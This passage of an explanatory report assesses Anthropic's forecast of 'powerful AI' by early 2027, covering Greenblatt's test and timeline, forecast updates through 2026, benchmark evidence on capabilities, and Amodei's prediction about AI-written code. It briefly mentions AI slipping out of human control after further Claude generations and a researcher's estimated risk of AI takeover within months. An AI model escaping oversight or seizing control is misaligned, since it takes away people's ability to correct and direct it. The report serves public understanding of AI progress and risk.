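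Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was appalled. In September he had compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that AI would slip out of human control after six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, less than three months.

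On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. That is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the danger, so the legal proposal roughly matches his stated goal, while the voluntary one falls far short. Both totals are probably too high, because the rule restricts only the newest model, and researchers could keep improving the next one with older models and their own ideas. And if Anthropic waits alone, its competitors don't slow down.

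Amodei says Anthropic does not do more alone because other developers would take the lead, including some in authoritarian states. He considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks companies can build AI safely and that its benefits are very large. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström replies on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

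Mowshowitz objects to the reasoning behind the whole company. Amodei says that Anthropic has to be among the leaders so that rivals will copy its safety practices, but he also admits that being ahead speeds everyone up. If the practices are "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them does not justify the speedup. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not take steps on its own to pace itself beyond accepting evaluators, and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. The 14-day wait and the six-week delay go slightly further than he expected, but they don't change that plan.

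By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and the earliest date Amodei had given in June for powerful AI was about six months away.

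## What would count as success or failure?

Anthropic never explained how anyone should score its forecast. Scoring needs a deadline, a probability, and a definition clear enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether the event had happened. The company gave a rough deadline, "early 2027", but no probability. Its definition of powerful AI includes no test, so people could observe the same model and disagree about whether it qualified. Outsiders also couldn't judge a model that a company kept private.

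Ryan Greenblatt made the most careful attempt to fix these problems in a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He replaced Amodei's description with a list of work AI would be able to take over, set a deadline, and worked out what should happen before then.

### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt thought that AI matching Amodei's description would be able to do three kinds of work:

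- **AI research and development.** AI could improve AI about as fast as human staff would, or faster, with people stepping in only rarely, for example to settle a trade-off between priorities.
- **Remote scientific research.** In most fields, AI could do virtually all the research work at any one company or laboratory that doesn't require being there in person, once it had the necessary background.
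- **Remote white-collar work.** AI could do the vast majority of office jobs, or parts of jobs, that people can do remotely.

He was asking what AI could do, so the forecast could come true without employers replacing anyone. AI also wouldn't have to do all of this work at once, since companies might not have enough chips. Greenblatt guessed from Amodei's figures for the number of copies that there would be enough of them to do more than a quarter of America's remote white-collar work.

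He took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, but allowed two extra months. If AI is not obviously capable of any of the three by the start of July 2027, he considers the forecast clearly false.

Automated AI research should be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for employees of AI companies, because the companies will try to automate their own work as soon as they can. Other professions may take longer, since AI would first need the specialised knowledge for each job. Greenblatt expected strong public evidence soon after powerful AI arrived, even if a company kept it internal at first. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation in which METR, the outside testing organisation where Cotra works, has already had deep access to Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up its research.

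### Is the bar too high?

Greenblatt's test looks harder to meet than the original definition, because Amodei's essay never mentions automating whole companies. Amodei requires AI smarter than a Nobel winner in "most relevant fields", which allows for some weaknesses. Near-complete automation allows for far fewer, because one missing skill can hold up an entire project. A model that is excellent at mathematics and programming but poor at choosing experiments might satisfy Amodei's wording on intelligence and fail all three of Greenblatt's conditions.

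Greenblatt also considered whether Amodei meant that each copy is as capable as one brilliant person, without the variety of viewpoints in a large organisation. If research depends on that variety, AI could do any single job and still be unable to run a laboratory. Greenblatt rejected this reading because it fits badly with the phrase "country of geniuses".

The rest of Amodei's list supports Greenblatt. The AI must be more skilled than the most capable people at everything a remote worker can do through a computer, and millions of copies must be able to collaborate. Such an AI should be able to do nearly all remote work. The requirement to work alone for "hours, days, or weeks" may also be more demanding than it sounds. Greenblatt was unsure whether this meant weeks of the AI's time or a person's. If it meant the AI's, a copy working at 100 times human speed would do about two years of human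 work in one week.

Greenblatt's test is easier in other respects. It doesn't require extremely good novels, and a model needs only one of the three abilities to avoid a clear failure. But he defined failure more precisely than success. If AI could run AI research in July 2027 but couldn't do most biology or office work, the forecast wouldn't be clearly false, but it wouldn't be true by his own account of powerful AI either. Most arguments in 2027 will probably be about cases like this.

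### What the forecast implied for 2026

Greenblatt wanted earlier signs that powerful AI was about to arrive, because waiting until mid-2027 would be a poor way to find out. He knew of none that Anthropic had published apart from Amodei's predictions about code, so he built a timeline for the company himself.

Greenblatt started from *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, which describes an AI that can replace the best AI researchers and a later one that can replace any remote worker. He placed powerful AI halfway between the two, a point the scenario reaches in September 2027. He thought real AI in October 2025 was only at the scenario's level for June 2025, which left 27 months of progress. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, developers would have to make that progress in 17 months, so he shortened every stage to roughly 60% of its original length.

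The table compares that timeline with what Greenblatt himself expected. "Speed-up" means how much faster research engineers would have to work to be as productive without AI. He measured tasks by how long they would take a competent engineer with no special knowledge of the project.

| Date | What the forecast implied | What Greenblatt expected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Speed-up of 1.8 times. AI completes most day-long tasks, and people write very little code by hand | AI completes about half of 3-hour tasks |
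| June 2026 | Speed-up of almost 3 times. AI completes most two-week tasks and nearly all tasks of a day or two | About half of 4-hour tasks |
| September 2026 | Speed-up of about 5 times. AI completes most tasks of many months and 90% of those that take a few weeks | About half of 6-hour tasks |
| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering, much faster than people | Speed-up of about 1.75 times. AI typically completes tasks of nearly a day |
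| February 2027 | AI does all or virtually all AI research and development | Speed-up of about 2 times. AI completes most day-long tasks |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Much the same as February, with a 6% chance of powerful AI |

The task lengths in the last column for March to September are interpolations that assume steady exponential growth from the 1.5 hours Greenblatt used for October 2025 to about 8 hours in December 2026. Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look like March in the timeline.

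Anthropic never endorsed Greenblatt's timeline, and AI could miss several of its milestones and still catch up if progress jumped. But the company's own later projections were slower. Greenblatt's timeline had projected that AI would handle two-week tasks in June 2026. Favaro and Clark's essay, published that month, projected weeks-long tasks for 2027.

The months themselves are evidence too. Greenblatt pointed out that anyone who gave even odds to powerful AI by early 2027 must have given it a substantial chance of coming sooner, presumably more than 25% before October 2026. If Anthropic had put it at exactly 25%, and October came without powerful AI, the 50% should have fallen to 33% even if nothing else had changed. (The remaining 25 points are a third of the 75 that are left.)

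### Why he thought it was only 6% likely

Greenblatt's main reason was that progress would have to be far faster than any trend he could find. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that this length had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Continuing the trend, Greenblatt expected AI to complete tasks of about 16 hours half the time by the end of 2026, but only 3-hour tasks 80% of the time. He halved the 16 hours to estimate performance on real work inside AI companies, which is messier than METR's tests.

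The timeline in the table requires much more than that. The task length rises from one day in March 2026 to two weeks (ten working days) in June, doubling about every four weeks.

Greenblatt considered several reasons why the trend might speed up, the most important being that AI would help to build better AI. He agreed that this would eventually matter a great deal, but not so soon, because engineering is only one part of research. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster.

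Another possibility was that each doubling would become easier than the last. An AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes can in principle keep working indefinitely, so task lengths might at some point shoot up. But automating engineering by the end of 2026 would have required this effect to take over almost completely within the next two doublings. He also did not want to count on a new method breaking the trend, since breakthroughs that large seem to come about once a decade.

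Greenblatt had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. AI had barely worked as a programming agent eighteen months earlier, and by late 2025 it was fairly good. Models were also going to exhaust every existing test within a year or two, so extrapolating far ahead relied on an abstraction that might not hold. This argument made him less certain, and he gave a 15% chance that engineers would be working more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

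Even that wouldn't have made him expect powerful AI on time. METR compares models with good engineers, while full automation means beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks, and AI has often taken more than a year to get from the first level to the second. He also expected that some of the last skills would be hard to train. He thought powerful AI might still be one to four years away after AI had automated engineering.

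The 6% already included some deference to Amodei and others with very short timelines, so his own arguments alone would have given a lower figure. He also said in advance that if AI met every milestone up to June 2026, he would raise his estimate for early 2027 only to about 15%. His disagreement with Anthropic was therefore partly about the last stretch, from automated engineers to AI that is better than experts at nearly everything, and events in 2026 could settle only some of it.

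### Did Anthropic mean 50%?

Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. That fits the web page's "we expect" but may be too high for the letter's "could emerge".

The letter also says that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which allows a rough check. Greenblatt read this as perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029. If powerful AI couldn't arrive before October 2026, that 80% can be spread evenly over the nearly 28 months from then until the end of the administration. Nine of those months fall before July 2027, which gives a 26% chance by then. Greenblatt thought the sentence could be consistent with about 25%. So 50% is a fair reading of the web page, but 25% fits the letter better.

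Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Greenblatt's 6%, for example, would score (1 − 0.06)², or about 0.88, if powerful AI arrived on time.

| Forecast | Score if powerful AI arrives by the deadline | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
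| 50% (the web page) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% (the letter) | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6% (Greenblatt) | 0.88 | 0.004 |

A forecast of 50% gets the same middling score whether or not powerful AI arrives. Greenblatt's forecast of 6% scores almost perfectly if it doesn't arrive and very badly if it does. On average, his forecast scores better than the 50% forecast whenever the true chance is below 28%, the midpoint between the two.

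A single result can't show who was the better forecaster. Suppose someone starts with no preference between Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6%. If July 2027 comes without powerful AI, they should put about 65% on Greenblatt's view, because that result was likely on his view but also unsurprising on Anthropic's. If powerful AI has arrived, they should put 89% on Anthropic's. Greenblatt himself warned against changing one's mind too much over one failed forecast, but he still wanted the people who made it to admit the miss and adjust their views.

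### How forecasts moved in 2026

Greenblatt had changed his forecast by April 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) explains that he had expected AI to handle tasks about four times longer than METR's figure if a computer could easily check the results. The real factor was around 20, and possibly over 100. On such tasks an agent can write its own tests and improve its program until it passes them, so occasional bad decisions do little damage. With some help at the start, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects that he gave it.

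He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to around 26%. He gave 30% to a slightly weaker milestone, the point at which an AI company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He didn't go higher because little AI research is easy to check. Most of it needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to pursue. When he gave AI a research task that depended on finding good ideas, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress.

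His median date for the weaker milestone was early 2031, meaning he thought it as likely as not to have happened by then. His median for AI that beats top experts at any important kind of remote research, which is closer to what Amodei means by powerful AI, was about three and a half years later. If an AI company had powerful AI in the spring of 2027, it would have arrived well before both dates.

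Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also moved his forecast earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that by August, AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the group's original scenario. Greenblatt's timeline for Anthropic had required about 160%, or 27 months of progress in 17 months.

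Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself had sped progress up by about 1.7 times, five months earlier than in their scenario. In 2025 Greenblatt had thought that engineers might need to become ten times faster to speed progress up that much. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive during 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50%.

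This is the biggest shift towards Anthropic's date since Greenblatt wrote his post, but it doesn't mean that the group expects the forecast to come true. Greenblatt placed powerful AI somewhat beyond an automated researcher, and the deadline falls in the middle of the year. Someone who was certain that an automated researcher would arrive in 2027, and thought every month equally likely, would see only a 50% chance of it arriving by the start of July. If it did, the forecast would at least not be a clear failure under Greenblatt's test.

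Others made similar changes after the METR report. Cotra, whom Greenblatt helped with the modelling, wrote that a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration kept compounding. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months, and that Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

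Greenblatt has been more skeptical of the largest estimates of how much AI helps. In the title of a post listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he wrote that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Claude Mythos Preview had really made Anthropic's employees four times more productive, as a survey of them suggested. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* quotes his private estimate that AI made research staff 1.7 times more productive.

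Many of the new forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it would be unfair to call their forecast wrong if companies did slow down. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast gave a date without that condition, so it could fail Greenblatt's test even if a deliberate slowdown caused the delay.

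## How close are the models of late 2026 to the definition?

By early December 2026, about two years after Amodei wrote his definition, AI had met its requirement for mathematics. AI still couldn't do all remote work better than the most capable people, and it worked alone for days mainly on tasks where a computer can check the result.

This evidence comes from several models made by competing companies, while the definition describes one system with every property. Anthropic and OpenAI have also kept some of their strongest models private, so outsiders can't check whether a model that proves famous theorems can also run a project.

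### Expert-level intellect

One of Amodei's examples of what powerful AI could do was proving unsolved theorems, and the most famous candidate was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger but appear at irregular intervals. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis tightly limits how far that estimate can be from the true count. Mathematicians usually state it in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. In this form, it says that, apart from one easily described set, all the inputs at which the function equals zero lie on a single straight line.

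AI went from a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis to an announced proof in just over three months. In August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but an unreleased version raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Human experts worked through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

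Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several different checking programs had confirmed the proof.

It is less clear what Claude could have done without Alpöge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he directed the search, starting with an easier case and then moving to one where two ideas might be combined. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have found a proof. Months earlier, he had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still checking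 it.

Nobody has yet explained Alpöge and Claude's proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Amodei's definition requires only a proof, so this doesn't count against the model on mathematics, though a Nobel winner can usually explain to colleagues why a result is true.

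The proof still came far earlier than experts had expected. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

In September, OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It was only the second Millennium problem anyone had solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Rumours circulated among mathematicians about where the proof had come from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

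In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven, which would be a low success rate for an employee but is very high for open research problems.

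An internal Anthropic model overturned two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science the same month. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) present the result in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the best methods took roughly n² steps. Researchers had assumed that no method could be substantially faster, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps. That would save at most about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers, so the discovery matters to theorists but not to programmers. The model also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, from 3 to 2.9995. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof.

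In physics, the evidence is about smaller problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. But the researchers had chosen well-defined questions for the model, and much of a great physicist's skill lies in choosing such questions.

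Evidence is weaker in biology, engineering and writing, which Amodei also named. A biologist has to test an idea on living cells, an engineer has to build the design, and readers disagree about novels. AlphaFold's developers at DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but the program only predicts the shapes of proteins. No general model has a public result in these three fields that is as easy to verify as the Riemann proof.

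There is also some direct evidence that models are weak at tasks whose answers can't be checked mechanically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, the outside testing organisation, found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also failed to design any AI evaluations that METR's staff found useful. Judging an argument is a large part of writing a good one, so the first result is a poor sign for the novels the definition calls for.

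Amodei required AI to be smarter than a Nobel winner in "most" relevant fields, and he listed five. AI clearly meets that standard only in mathematics. Programming is the next closest, but even if it qualified, AI would still need to meet the standard in biology, engineering or writing for a majority.

### Remote work through ordinary interfaces

Powerful AI must be able to do anything a remote worker does through a computer, better than the most capable people in the world. The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of this, though its standard is lower. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 real projects that 358 freelancers had completed for pay. The Decoder puts the projects' combined value at $144,000, or about $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's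 work to be at least as good.

| When published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best of the agents tested | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

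The sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is the strongest evidence that AI is getting better at ordinary paid work. Some of the rise came from scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, which the Center for AI Safety improved for the July tests. Fable 5.2 also did much better than its nearest competitors, so its 41.3% doesn't represent the industry as a whole.

Fable 5.2 still fell short of the freelancer on almost six projects in ten. Even a score of 100% would show only that AI matches one paid professional on each project, which is well below the level of the most capable people in the world. Freelance projects also have a clear end, whereas a remote employee has to deal with colleagues, shifting priorities and work that nobody has described properly.

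Tests of computer use have a similar limit. OSWorld sets everyday tasks in real desktop programs, and Amodei says Anthropic's models had reached 65–70% by February 2026. Xie and colleagues (2024), who introduced the test in *OSWorld*, found that people completed about 72% of the tasks, but these people were students who didn't know some of the software well. Matching them would show that a model can use a computer about as well as an ordinary person, and Amodei's definition requires much more than that.

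He also expected powerful AI to control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Current agents can send commands to a machine that already has software controls. Running a series of experiments that produces useful results is harder, and success at sending commands is little evidence that an agent can do it.

### Long tasks done alone

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much AI can do without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes an average of the successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs:

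p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes, p is the chance that the agent succeeds, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The value of k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

The time horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

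In late 2025 Greenblatt projected a horizon of 16 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% success rate on 3-hour tasks. Those two figures imply that k is about 0.83. With the same k, a model whose horizon is a 40-hour working week would have these chances:

| Time a person needs | Chance the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% |
| 4 hours | 87% |
| 8 hours | 79% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 50% |
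| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 24% |

The curve implies that such a model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more short tasks.

The best public models now have a horizon of about a working week. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, after METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is faster than Greenblatt's estimate for 2025, which was every four and a half months.

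A 40-hour horizon is well ahead of what forecasters expected a year ago. It is two and a half times Greenblatt's projection, or about six months ahead of it at the 2025 rate. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the top of her likely range, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

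That is still behind what Anthropic's date required. Greenblatt halved METR's figure to allow for messier real work, and doing the same here turns 40 hours into 20, or two and a half working days. In his timeline for powerful AI by March 2027, models passed that level in the spring of 2026.

All these figures have wide error bars. The version of METR's test in use early in 2026 had only about 230 tasks, and none would take a person more than 30 hours. METR (2026) said that its horizon estimates were therefore often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By May it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. If the new tasks leave a similar uncertainty, "about a week" could mean anything from 20 to 80 hours. The low end would be only slightly above the old trend.

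The speed of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change each horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

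Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. It found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early progress on METR's chart was easier to achieve than the progress of 2026.

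### Real work is messier

METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success. The professionals it compares AI with don't know the project in advance, so they are like new hires. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published on real research tasks inside the company. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. These numbers suggest a time horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about 40 hours on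 METR's tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests an even larger gap. Naam converted models' scores on other tests into METR's units and estimated that the best model in September could complete tasks of 26.7 hours 80% of the time. His estimates from internal company data were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The test-based estimate was 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure.

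His ratio of 133 is probably too high, because his conversion goes far beyond what METR has measured. On the curve above, a one-week horizon at 50% corresponds to about seven and a half hours at 80%, which is closer to 40 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also discusses critics' objections that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal scores unfairly, and that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. OpenAI also counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention, whereas Amodei's definition lets AI ask for clarification, as an employee would.

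These objections narrow the gap but are unlikely to close it. At the other extreme, Greenblatt found in April that AI could do months of useful work on large software projects whose results a computer could easily check. How long AI can work alone therefore depends on the task, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Amodei's definition does not exclude work that is hard to check.

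### Reliability

Amodei didn't list reliability separately, but nobody can leave AI alone for weeks if it makes careless mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, measures such mistakes with 544 questions that people find easy. It includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When the researchers asked the questions repeatedly, along with close variants, and gave credit only for consistently correct answers, the average fell to 86%. A model that was right 97% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would also score about 86% if it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row.

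Misreading images and other visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with these errors than with text. That matters for computer use, because an agent that misreads a screen may click the wrong button and then build on the mistake. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and hide the worst. By that account, equally advanced models can produce the Riemann proof and misread an image.

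ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. It consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%.

By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Amodei's definition allows a system made of several parts, so using an adapted setup is fair. But a person starting a new job doesn't need an engineer to adapt the job first, so the lower scores better indicate how models cope with something new.

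### Copies and speed

The definition calls for millions of copies that can work separately or together. AI companies have shown that dozens can collaborate on a very large project. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

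A month later the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), it reports that dozens of agents directed by its staff finished in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

These projects suit teams of agents unusually well. People had already worked out both proofs, so the agents had a plan to follow, and Lean immediately checked whether each piece was right. A large piece of original research has neither advantage. Dozens of copies are also far fewer than millions. A company would need enough chips to run millions at once, and results from a team of dozens don't show whether millions could work together usefully.

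Speed is the easiest property to establish. By Amodei's figures, the models of 2024 already read and wrote at least ten times faster than people. The advantage is smaller on whole tasks. METR's figure of "several times faster" includes the time agents spend waiting for programs to run, which Amodei's figure leaves out.

### Property by property

| Property of powerful AI | Early December 2026 | Reason |
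|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | Met in mathematics. Strong on well-defined physics problems, with no comparable evidence in biology or writing |
| Uses every interface of a remote worker, better than the best people | Partly met | Agents have the interfaces, but the best one matched a paid professional on only 41.3% of freelance projects |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | About a working week at 50% success on METR's tests, and two or three hours on OpenAI's real tasks |
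| Reliable enough to be left alone, which the definition implies | Not shown | The best models averaged 86% on easy questions when they had to be right consistently |
| Controls laboratory equipment and robots, and directs experiments | Not shown | Sending commands is easy, but that doesn't demonstrate a useful programme of experiments |
| Reads and writes at 10–100 times human speed | Met | Models could do this by 2024, though they finish whole tasks only several times faster than people |
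| Runs as millions of copies | Not shown | The largest proof projects used dozens |
| Copies work together as people do | Partly met | Teams of agents completed huge proofs, with a human plan and automatic checking |

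## Did AI come to write nearly all the code?

By most measures, AI was not writing nearly all code by the dates Amodei gave. By mid-2026 it was writing most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. Programmers across the wider industry estimated its share at a little under half.

### The prediction

On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said in answer to a question about jobs that he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The first deadline ran out in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

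The word "may" makes the second half of the prediction much weaker than the first, and people who repeat it often leave the word out. Amodei also did not say whose code he meant. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, fit it to other people's code and judge whether its design was secure. He expected AI to take over those jobs too, but gave no date.

Journalists took Amodei to mean all the code in the world. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code in software that customers use. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the answer depends on which code is counted.

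Amodei defended the prediction by applying it to his own company. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East used the first answer for its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. The same month Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, told NPR that Claude Code wrote "most code" but declined to give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025).

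In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places". He recalled making it eight or nine months earlier, but he had made it eleven months earlier. His dating would move the first deadline to the end of 2025.

### What counts as code

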